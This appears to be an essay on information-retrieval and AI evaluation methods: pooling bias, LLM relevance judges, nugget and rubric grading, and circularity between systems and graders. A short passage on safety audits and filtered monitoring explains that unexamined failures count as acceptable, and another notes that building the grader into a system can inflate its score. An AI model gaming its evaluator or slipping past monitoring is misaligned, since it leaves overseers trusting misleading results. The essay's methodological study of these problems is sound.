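Neural search systems can match a query with a document that shares none of its words, so evaluations based on old pools may be unfair to them. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, tested this on the 2019 Deep Learning track, whose pools included the top ten results from both neural and traditional runs. They built new pools from about half of the traditional runs, used them to score the remaining systems, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full pools. They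 then did the same with half of the neural runs. The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings, averaged over ten random splits, with systems scored by nDCG over the first ten results.

| Task | Pool built from | Tau among traditional systems | Tau among neural systems | Tau among all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Traditional runs | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Documents | Neural runs | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
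| Passages | Traditional runs | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages | Neural runs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With traditional pools, 16 to 19% of all pairs changed order, and neural systems tended to score too low. On a measure based only on the rank of the first relevant result, tau for all systems fell to zero for passages and -0.19 for documents. But the track had only 11 traditional runs for each task, compared with 26 or 27 neural ones, so the traditional pools were built from far fewer runs. Some of these effects may come from the small pools rather than the type of system, as Yilmaz and colleagues partly acknowledge.

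Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin got a much more reassuring result with the 1999 collection. They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25, the word-matching formula, on its topics. They then pooled the top 50 results from each with those from 52 runs from 1999 that had never contributed to the pools. The new pool contained 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. New assessors, who could consult the old judgments to see how their predecessors had interpreted each topic, found only 158 of these documents relevant. Adding their judgments barely changed the ranking of the 134 runs. Tau between the old and new rankings by mean average precision was 0.993, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order.

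Depth probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Assessors in 1999 read more than 1,700 documents per topic from 71 runs, while the simulated pools of 2020 took ten documents from each of a handful of runs. The systems in the 2022 check were also fairly weak. The researchers had trained the neural models on other data without adjusting them to this collection. Two of the three scored below plain BM25. A stronger system might find more relevant documents that nobody has judged. Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely that any system would find enough of them, and rank them high enough, to be scored unfairly. That seems reasonable for a collection this small and this thoroughly judged, but most newer collections are larger and less thoroughly judged.

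Even here, an average could hide a large effect on a single topic. On topic 432, where most automatic systems did very badly, one neural run moved up 53 places once assessors had judged its new documents, although its score rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

### Judging what the new system brings

The obvious remedy is to judge a new system's unjudged results before scoring it. This is slow and expensive with human assessors, but a model grader can do it in hours. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the top 100 results of 11 search systems on four datasets. The systems fell into six families, five built on different neural models and one on BM25. For each family in turn, they counted the documents that only that family had found as not relevant, then ranked the systems again.

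| Dataset | Pairs that swapped | Largest loss in nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

Pooling bias was therefore a real problem on two datasets and almost absent on the other two, where the families' results overlapped more. Restoring GPT-4.1's missing labels removed all 19 swaps. That was guaranteed, because a swap was defined as a departure from the ranking with every label in place. The experiment is good evidence of how much harm the missing labels did, but it can't show that human assessors would have produced the same ranking.

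Nelson and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase showed that the repair is affordable. They used the method to compare 62 versions of a news search system over four weeks. This took 766,350 judgments, which cost about $800. Judging each version separately would have taken almost five times as many.

New judgments can also change how old systems rank against each other. nDCG divides a system's total by the best possible total for the query, which may rise when a new system finds more relevant documents. The rise differs between queries, so two old systems can in principle swap ranks even though their results haven't changed. When Nelson and colleagues added the systems in 500 random orders, this happened only to pairs whose final scores were within 0.001 of each other.

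A worse complication arises when one grader made the old judgments and another makes the new ones. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) withheld systems from two human-judged TREC collections and had models fill the resulting gaps in the judgments. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 filled them, a withheld system moved further from its proper rank the more gaps it had. GPT-3.5 tends to grade more leniently than people, so a system with many gaps was graded more leniently than the others. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found it better to have GPT-3.5 judge the entire pool again, which made the grading equally lenient for every system. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 to 0.90 with the human one.

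Meta's Llama 3.1 filled the gaps with much less disturbance. The paper attributes this to better agreement with human labels, but its figures don't support that explanation. With the kind of prompt used for gap-filling, Llama's kappa with the human assessors was at most 0.06, far below GPT-3.5's 0.24 to 0.29. Only a version of Llama trained on the human labels agreed well with them, and the gap-filling test didn't use that version. Perhaps Llama's labels were about as generous overall as the assessors', which would keep a new system near its correct rank even if many individual labels were wrong.

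Another approach tries to reproduce the original assessor's judgment. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes training a small model for each topic on one person's judgments, then using it to label the documents that person never read. This should apply the same standard to every document, including any peculiarities in how the assessor interpreted the topic.

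The number of unjudged documents is a poor guide to how much they distort the rankings. In the conversational collections, withholding systems from the pool left more documents unjudged in later turns than in earlier ones. But fewer of those documents were relevant, and the rankings computed with judgments missing were closer to those computed with the full set.

### Satisfied searchers who missed most of it

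Pooling bias is a problem for comparisons, but incompleteness matters more when somebody needs to know how much a search has found. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985) said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on every point, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. The study found 79% precision and 20% recall, so the lawyers believed they had three quarters of the relevant documents when they had about a fifth.

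The lawyers could not have learned from the search results how many relevant documents they were missing. In more than half of the 40 searches that Blair and Maron measured, precision was above 80% and recall was no higher than 20%. The search with the lowest recall, 2.8%, had perfect precision. The lawyers also judged documents carefully, giving almost perfectly consistent verdicts when Blair and Maron showed them some documents again without telling them. Two paralegals had done the searching. When the lawyers searched for themselves on five of the requests, their recall averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

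The missing documents also differed in kind from the ones the searches found. One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word along with some names. People who criticized what had happened called it an accident, but those involved, and possibly to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. The search was therefore most likely to miss documents from the people whose words might matter most in court.

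Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, disputed Blair and Maron's conclusion from these figures that full-text search works badly in large collections and that having people assign subject terms would be better. He objected that they had not tested any manually indexed system or compared a large collection with a small one. An earlier evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service with professional indexers and over 700,000 documents, had found much the same trade-off between precision and recall. Narrow Medlars searches had 80% precision and 19% recall, almost exactly the lawyers' result. Broad searches reached 89% recall, but precision fell to 20% and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents per search. Salton considered the lawyers' result typical, and even good for people who want a few useful documents quickly.

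Salton seems right that the study gives no reason to prefer manual indexing. Recall figures from different studies are hard to compare anyway, because they depend on how hard each team looked for what was missing, and Blair and Maron sometimes spent over 40 hours on one request. But Salton's objection doesn't address the gap between 75% and 20%, and a typical result can still badly mislead the people who rely on it.

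### Where AI tests have the same fault

AI tests mostly avoid pooling bias in its original form. The evaluator grades each new model's answers, so no answer counts as wrong merely because it is new. But the prompts usually stay the same, and existing models may have influenced which ones were included.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, is a well-known case. Its organizers first put each proposed question to several leading models and rejected questions that the models could answer. This makes a test harder, but it also treats the models used for filtering differently from all others. Suppose that models A and B each pass 80% of 1,000 prompts, as follows:

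| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 700 | 100 |
| A fails | 100 | 100 |

If the evaluator keeps only the 200 prompts that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. If A answers the same prompts again, it will probably pass a few, because some of its failures were bad luck. Using prompts that older models failed makes a newcomer look better by comparison, whereas pooling bias from old pools makes it look worse than it is.

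Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered language tests with different models and found that how the remaining systems ranked could depend heavily on which model did the filtering. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models relied on the least reliable labels. An evaluator can limit the problem by leaving the filtering models off the leaderboard, or by adding an unfiltered random set of prompts and reporting its results separately.

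Reference answers can favour some models as well. AlpacaEval 2 takes all of its reference answers from one model, a version of GPT-4. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings on AlpacaEval changed with the choice of reference model. A checklist compiled from existing models' answers is more like a pool, because a new model gets no credit for a valid point that none of them made. A reusable list of nuggets has the same weakness.

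Safety audits most resemble the lawyers' case. An audit team tries to provoke failures and reports those it finds, and a company that monitors a model in use may have people read only the conversations that an automatic filter flagged. In both cases, anything that nobody examined counts as acceptable by default. A search system loses credit when a relevant document goes ungraded, but an AI model looks safer than it is when a failure goes ungraded. The number of failures found is only a minimum, and it depends on the search method. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) compared 18 ways of attacking models and found none that was uniformly effective, so a model that resists the one attack an auditor tried may still be vulnerable to others.

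If people confirm that 95% of the flagged conversations are harmful, the filter has high precision, but we still don't know how many harmful conversations it missed.

### Estimating what nobody graded

The most direct way to find out is to grade a random sample of what was left. Suppose that a filter has passed 10,000 outputs, and people read 300 of them and find no failures. If 1% of the outputs were failures, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%, but up to 100 failures may remain. To get that limit down to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. (This assumes that they recognize every failure they read. Errors in the grades need a correction of their own.)

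Blair and Maron ran into this problem. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so they would have needed an enormous sample from the whole database. Instead, they drew random samples from parts of it that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and mixed these with ordinary search results so that the lawyers didn't know which were which. They didn't count relevant documents outside those parts, so 20% recall is an upper limit.

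Stratified sampling avoids that gap by taking something from every part. The evaluator divides the ungraded items into groups, samples the suspicious groups more heavily, and weights each result by the size of its group:

$$\hat{F} = \sum_h N_h \frac{f_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of items in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number that people read, $f_h$ is the number of failures among those, and $\hat{F}$ is the estimated total. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs look suspicious and 9,000 don't:

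| Group | Outputs | Outputs read | Failures found | Estimated failures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 | about 60 to 150 |
| Not suspicious | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 | about 1 to 166 |

The estimate is 130 failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group that looked harmless, where a single graded failure counts as 30 in the estimate. An evaluator who skipped that group would get a more precise figure, but it would cover only failures in the other outputs.

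Search researchers use similar samples to check their pools. Soboroff (2007) reports that assessors in TREC's 2006 web track judged a shallow pool, then a random sample of further documents, and that the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European conference on search evaluation, describe stratified samples as fair but perhaps less reusable. A sample can accurately represent the runs it came from and still contain few of the documents that a later system returns.

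A random sample is impossible when there is no list to draw from, as when an audit team invents its own attacks. Two teams that work separately can still roughly estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between their finds. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct ways to make a model fail, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, the total is 30/0.3 = 100. The teams found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easier failures, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it was.

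## Grading long answers by facts and rubrics

AI models word each answer differently, so evaluators can't reuse judgments of whole answers. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to judge every variant by hand in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. But good answers to the same question share facts even when they share no sentences, so an evaluator can list those facts once and check which of them each new answer contains.

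### From a list of facts to a score

TREC adopted this method in 2003 for questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which have no single short answer. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes an earlier trial with 25 questions and eight systems. An assessor read all the systems' answers and wrote a list of nuggets, each specific enough to judge as present or absent in an answer. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning no answer could be good without them. TREC later called the rest "okay". Finally, the assessor looked for each nugget in each answer, matching by meaning rather than wording.

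One system answered the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with five fragments of news stories. They described an actor who had been paralyzed in a fall from his horse, had become a spokesman for the cause, and was starring in a television remake of *Rear Window*.

| Nugget | Label | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | vital | yes |
| Accident | vital | yes |
| Treatment or therapy | vital | no |
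| Spinal cord injury activist | okay | yes |
| Wrote an autobiography | okay | no |
| Human embryo research activist | okay | no |

Recall counts only the vital nuggets, so here it is 2/3. Precision is harder, because someone would have to count every fact in the answer, and assessors who tried this found it unworkable. (It's hard to say how many facts there are in the fragment about *Rear Window*.) Voorhees used length instead. An answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. Precision is 1 if the answer stays within the allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the length. This answer has three nuggets and about 170 characters, well under its allowance of 300, so its precision is 1. The final score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

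$$F = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)PR}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{26 \times 1 \times 0.667}{25 \times 1 + 0.667} \approx 0.68$$

The trial used $\beta = 5$, which gives recall much more weight than precision. If the same three nuggets had appeared in 1,000 characters of text, precision would have dropped to 0.3, but the score would have dropped only to 0.64. A false statement lowers the score no more than a true but useless one of the same length.

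Two assessors graded every answer, each with their own list of nuggets. Their scores put the eight systems in the same order except for one nearly tied pair. When the same assessors had given each answer an overall mark out of ten, they had disagreed about the order of four of the 28 pairs. With only eight systems, this is modest evidence that grading by nuggets made the rankings more consistent. The second assessor still scored every system higher, by up to 0.11.

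### Which facts are vital

The labels can affect the score as much as the answer does, even when graders agree completely on what the answer contains. If the assessor had labeled Reeve's treatment "okay" rather than "vital", the answer would have contained every vital nugget and scored 1. If the assessor had labeled the accident "okay" instead, the answer would have scored 0.51.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, measured how much these labels vary. Nine people labeled each official nugget for 189 TREC questions as vital or okay. System rankings based on one person's labels had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.92 with the official ranking, depending on the year, so about 4 to 6% of system pairs changed order. These figures reflect only part of the possible disagreement, because everyone used the same nuggets and the same record of which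 answers contained them.

The strict division into vital and okay also produced many zeros. One question about the F-16 had a single vital nugget, that the first F-16s were built in 1974, and an answer without it scored zero. The median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003 and on 44 of the 75 in 2005.

Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy, which they adapted from research on summaries, is the nugget pyramid. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who call it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. These are the weights from ten assessors for AARP, an American organization for people over 50:

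| Nugget | Official label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors' organization | vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or over | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organization | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of its work | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
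| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | okay | 0.0 |

Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all the nuggets, here 3.9:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{m \in A} w_m}{\sum_{n \in V} w_n}$$

$A$ is the set of nuggets in the answer, $V$ is the whole list, and $w$ is a nugget's weight. An answer with the first three nuggets has a recall of 2.7/3.9, or 0.69, compared with 0.75 under the official labels. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research spending gets 0.08 instead of zero.

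Rankings from the pyramid agreed better with rankings from one assessor's labels than the official labels' rankings did, with an average tau of 0.93 to 0.94. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the pyramid included each assessor's own labels. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, but the full reduction in zeros required about five assessors.

NIST tried pyramids at full scale in 2006, and *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) compared them with one assessor's labels. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.987 for systems but 0.870 for answers to single questions. Pyramid scores also separated more systems, with statistically significant differences for 617 of 1,711 pairs, compared with 557 for the single assessor's labels. Individual assessors weren't always consistent. For a question on Prince Edward's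 wedding, one first labelled the couple's long courtship vital and later only okay.

Dang and Lin acknowledge that a pyramid doesn't reflect any single person's priorities. Someone investigating AARP's finances might care most about its endorsement income, which has a weight of only 0.1. Dang and Lin also scored each answer separately under each assessor's labels and then averaged the scores. The results were almost the same as the pyramid's, with a correlation of 0.985 even for single answers.

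### Models that write and match nuggets

Nuggets came back into wide use with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system searches for documents and writes an answer from them. TREC started a RAG track in 2024. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the track's organizers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both parts of the grading. For each topic, the model read the relevant documents, built a list of nuggets, labelled them vital or okay and kept at most 20. It then marked each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by each answer. An answer's main score is the share of vital nuggets it fully supports.

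Human assessors graded answers from 45 systems on 56 of the 301 topics. On 36 topics they edited nuggets that the model had drafted, which took about an hour per topic. On the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took two and a half hours per topic. They matched nuggets to answers by hand on all 56 topics.

The fully automatic system ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from edited nuggets, but only 0.73 with the ranking from nuggets that people wrote. Having fewer topics explains some of the drop, since tau was 0.83 for a subset of 20 topics with edited nuggets. The rest may reflect anchoring, where assessors who start from a model's draft end up with a similar list.

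Agreement on individual answers was much lower. On the topics with edited nuggets, tau across individual answers was 0.33, so the automatic and human scores put roughly a third of the pairs of answers in opposite order. Tau rose to 0.60 when the model used the nuggets people had edited and did only the matching. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic method inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a particular answer.

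The 2025 round repeated the comparison with longer questions and newer models. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, list scores for 20 systems whose answers people graded on 22 topics. Those scores give the following averages and tau values:

| Who settled the nuggets | Who matched them | Average score | Tau with the human-matched ranking |
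|---|---|---|---|
| Models drafted, people edited | People | 25% | |
| Models drafted, people edited | Model | 34% | 0.84 |
| Models | Model | 39% | 0.78 |

A tau of 0.84 is good enough for a rough ranking, but every system scored higher when a model did the matching. In 2024 the model had been the stricter grader, giving full support to 27% of the edited nuggets, compared with 36% for people. The model, the questions and the assessors' task had all changed somewhat, so it's hard to say why the difference reversed. Using the 2024 difference to correct the 2025 scores would have made them worse.

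Results from other TREC tracks are weaker. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write nuggets as questions with acceptable answers, so that "305 feet" and "93 meters" both count for the height of the Statue of Liberty. System rankings based on these nuggets had a tau of 0.73 with rankings based on human-written nuggets, and 0.51 with rankings from fully manual grading. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison of manual and automatic assessment in which tau was 0.89 across 75 systems but 0.51 among the top 20. AP correlation exposes the same weaker agreement on how to rank strong systems.

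These results favour having people choose the facts and a model look for them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) notes that the cost of manual matching had held nugget grading back, and that models can now do the matching while people still decide what to match. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes using human-curated nuggets for all reports, with manual matching for short reports and model matching for long ones. Having a model choose the nuggets also makes them easier for a competing system to guess, a form of circularity that *Insider Knowledge* (2026) examines.

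### Rubrics in medicine, law and professional work

A rubric extends the same idea beyond facts to criteria such as reasoning, caution or presentation, which can be worth different numbers of points. In HealthBench, physicians write criteria for each health conversation and give each one between -10 and +10 points, so harmful advice can cancel credit for good advice. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible.

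Law has a longer history of grading this way, because examiners have to defend their grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading written legal answers. Some German point schemes attach every point to a step in the expected solution, others reserve a share for method and style, and others leave some points to the grader's overall impression. Nagl would drop the points for overall impression, because another grader can't check them. In one German mock exam, grades for the same script were 5.25 points apart without a scheme and 2.94 with one, on an 18-point scale. That is a clear improvement, but a gap of almost three points is still large.

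Agreement on single criteria varies widely. People agreed almost perfectly on *MKA*'s narrow professional criteria but much less on HealthBench's, and the law results fall in between. Nagl reports a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys on yes-or-no criteria that attorneys wrote for a test of legal research, and of 0.71 to 0.73 between model graders and the majority of three attorneys. The models' higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean they graded better than the attorneys, because a majority is steadier than one person and therefore easier to agree with. A model's kappa with experts was 0.59 on a Chinese set of more than 12,000 legal criteria.

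Good criteria take a long time to write. One item for a Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. Models can draft rubrics much faster, but Nagl finds that model-written rubrics have fallen short of expert-written ones in the comparisons so far.

### Does splitting the judgment make it objective?

Splitting a judgment into small questions makes graders more consistent, but some of that consistency may come from the checklist's author settling questions on which the graders still disagree. Suppose two graders give an essay 6 and 8 because one overlooked a paragraph. If the checklist includes that paragraph's main point, both will look for it and the disagreement will disappear. Now suppose they read equally carefully, but one cares more about accuracy and the other about clarity. A checklist with seven items on accuracy and three on clarity will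 also bring their scores together, but only because its author chose to give accuracy more weight.

Even small questions leave some room for judgment. In 2006 a research group entered the same 137 answers twice in a TREC task, without realizing that NIST's assessors would grade both copies. Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering*, report that the assessors found 86 nuggets in one copy and 89 in the other, but found 13% of the nuggets in only one of the two. Overlap was 0.97 for questions about the transport of goods and 0.54 for questions about someone's position on an issue. The nuggets that assessors missed tended to be abstract. There were only six questions of each type, but it makes sense that "shipped by sea" is easier to spot than "has reservations about the policy".

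How much each criterion covers is another hidden choice. The nugget list for AARP includes its endorsement income twice, in nearly the same words, so an answer that mentions it probably gets credit twice. Li and colleagues merge such duplicates. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) criticize the pyramid method for evaluating summaries because it has no systematic rule for what counts as one unit, and they break summaries into finer questions and answers instead. This makes the units more uniform, but a topic that takes many small facts to describe will still carry more weight than one that takes few.

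Then someone has to combine the verdicts. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, have a model grade a passage from 0 to 3 on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit. One version adds up the four grades, and a total of 5 or 6 means "related", a label for passages that don't answer the query. A passage with 3 for exactness, 3 for topicality and 0 for the other two would get that label even though it answers the query exactly. Farzi and Dietz chose the thresholds that best matched human judgments on a development set. This is sensible, but it means that grading by separate criteria still depends on people's overall judgments.

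The evidence least favourable to rubrics comes from JudgmentBench, which Nagl also reviews. Practising attorneys graded a model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. Their judgments correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at 0.15 when they used rubrics. Nagl points out that this test may be unfair to rubrics, because the better answers were better in every respect at once, which is easy to see in a direct comparison, and because nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand. Still, a detailed rubric can evidently miss differences that experts notice immediately.

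One way to test whether a shared rubric removes disagreement or only moves it into the writing of the rubric is to have separate teams write their own rubrics for the same task. If their scores differ much more than those of two graders who share a rubric, the disagreement has moved. Voorhees's trial did roughly this, and the scores changed but the rankings held. Dang and Lin considered asking several assessors to write nuggets from scratch but ruled it out because of the cost. Most figures for agreement on criteria therefore come from graders who share one list, so they don't measure disagreement about what should be on it.

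### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A shared list is least fair to a good answer that its writers didn't expect. In Voorhees's trial, the assessors wrote their nuggets after reading every system's answers, so they could still add useful facts they hadn't expected. The RAG track takes its nuggets from documents, so a true and relevant fact from anywhere else gets no credit. This is a kind of pooling bias.

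In law the problem can affect a whole line of argument. German examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it differs from the model solution. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the candidate answers A in a certain way. A candidate who defensibly answers A differently never reaches B. Marking that answer out of ten limits it to four points, while marking it out of four could give full marks for much less work. The examiner has to decide which is fairer.

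Model graders may make this worse by favoring the usual view. In a Thai bar-exam study, three examiners split over an issue that the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders of legal answers on unexpected but valid solutions.

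Rubrics can also miss an unexpected failure. In a Polish study, a model grader given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. When a rubric adds up points, many small successes can outweigh one error that should fail the answer, unless the rubric's author anticipated that error and gave it a large enough penalty.

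Nagl suggests giving credit for the argument as well as the result, writing separate paths for known alternatives, and having a person review answers that fit none of them. A rubric could also set aside up to a tenth of the points for sound work it doesn't cover, as long as the grader explains the award in writing. If an answer exposes a gap in the rubric, the evaluator should correct the criteria and regrade every affected answer. To find such gaps, an evaluator can have experts read some of the lowest- and highest-scoring answers without the rubric and say which scores look wrong.

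## Model graders that resemble the systems they grade

Checking answers against nuggets and rubrics is slow, so evaluators increasingly use language models to do it. The systems being tested often are, or contain, language models too. An evaluation is circular when the system contains, learned from or closely resembles its grader. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the grader will mark the system's mistakes as correct. This error is systematic, so adding prompts doesn't average it out.

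### The case for machine judges

Model graders are attractive mainly because they cost less than human judges. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) that judging TREC's 1999 collection took more than 700 hours and cost about $15,000. In early 2023 they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 redo the 10,828 judgments from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track for $111.90, or about a cent each.

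The model matched the assessors poorly on individual passages. Kappa was 0.26, half the 0.52 that an earlier experiment had found between two sets of human judgments, and the overlap calculated from the published counts was 31%. Using the model's judgments changed the ranking of the 63 runs much less. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.86 with the official ranking, so about 7% of pairs changed order. Voorhees had also found low overlap and stable rankings when one human assessor replaced another.

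Faggioli and colleagues nevertheless set out a case against fully automatic judging, on the grounds that search systems exist to help people, so people should decide what is useful. They also warned that a model used for both ranking and judging would get an inflated score, while systems that work differently, such as by matching words, might score too low.

TREC tried machine judging in a live evaluation in 2024. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared human judgments with those of UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method Microsoft uses for its Bing search engine. UMBRELA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. The organizers took new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so judgments of them could not have been in the model's training data.

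On the 27 topics that NIST's assessors judged in the usual way, the two rankings of 77 runs had a tau of 0.89 when runs were scored by nDCG over the first 20 results, and 0.94 over the first 100. On single topics, tau over the first 20 results averaged only 0.55, so most of the agreement again came from averaging across topics. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole runs perform.

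They also had assessors judge only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, with or without seeing its grades. This cut the number of passages to read by about 40%, but the rankings agreed no better with the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's own did. They took this as a sign that human help adds little. But the comparison is weak because each procedure used a different set of about 30 topics, and differences between topics could easily hide a modest benefit.

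### What happens at the top of the ranking

Clarke and Dietz, who both helped write the 2023 paper, reanalysed the TREC data and broadly reproduced the overall result. But among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, tau fell to 0.51, as mentioned earlier, which means the grader and the assessors ordered about one pair in four differently. The assessors ranked the grader's top system fifth.

These figures show that nobody should use UMBRELA's ranking to choose among the leading systems of that year. They are weaker evidence that a model is worse than a person at ranking them. The leading systems had similar scores, only 27 topics had manual judgments, and no second human team judged the same topics. A second team might also have put the leaders in a different order.

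Clarke and Dietz's second analysis addresses circularity. Many search systems end with a re-ranker, which reorders the results of a first search to improve the ranking. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's grades for this final step, then scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and the human ones.

| Systems compared | Tau with people, original runs | Tau with people, after re-ranking with the grader |
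|---|---|---|
| Top 60 of 75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | -0.40 |

The tau of -0.40 is less striking than it looks because it comes from only five systems. Five systems make ten pairs, and the two rankings disagreed on the order of seven. Unrelated rankings would produce a tau this low or lower about one time in four. The drop from 0.84 to 0.63 is harder to dismiss, although circularity may not account for all of it. Giving every system the same final step also makes their results more alike, so systems are more likely to swap places in the ranking.

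After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the grader, close to a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgments. A researcher who saw only the grader's scores would think the task was nearly solved.

Re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved the scores people gave the systems, so honest developers have a good reason to build such a grader into their systems. A developer might also do so to inflate a system's ranking, since one run designed to score well with the grader ranked far higher under its judgments than under human ones.

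### Can a judge recognize something better than itself?

Soboroff (2024) argues more generally in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a judge and a search system do the same task, since both predict which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats the judge's predictions as the answer key and measures how well the system's predictions match them. The answer key would get a perfect score, so no system can score higher, and a system loses points wherever it is right and the key is wrong.

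This also applies to keys written by people, but there the limit is human performance, which search engines have traditionally aimed for. If a model writes the key, the limit is that model's performance. Soboroff therefore expects a newer, better model to score worse than the old one that made the judgments.

An experiment that Soboroff and two colleagues published in 2001 shows how this can happen. They replaced TREC's judgments with random picks from the pool, and the best systems scored like the worst. Other researchers later explained that such a test rewards systems for finding the documents that many other systems find. The best systems find documents that others miss, so their results were as unusual as those of the worst.

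A small example shows how much of the argument carries over to rankings. Suppose that a grader answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 90 right, and that its answers become the key:

| System | Correct answers | Score against the grader's key |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the grader | 90 | 100 |
| Makes 5 errors, all of which the grader also makes | 95 | 95 |
| Makes no errors | 100 | 90 |
| Makes 5 errors, none of which the grader makes | 95 | 85 |

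The copy of the grader comes first although it is the worst of the four, as Soboroff's argument predicts. But the perfect system still beats the last one, even though both are better than the grader. The ceiling limits the score, and it is the shared errors that spoil the order. If a system is right with probability $a$, the grader with probability $g$, and their errors are independent, the expected score is

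$$ag + (1-a)(1-g)$$

This score rises with $a$ as long as the grader is right more than half the time. With $g = 0.9$, systems that are right 92% and 98% of the time score 83.6% and 88.4%, so their order is correct and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. A weak grader can therefore rank stronger systems if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, which is probably not the case for related models.

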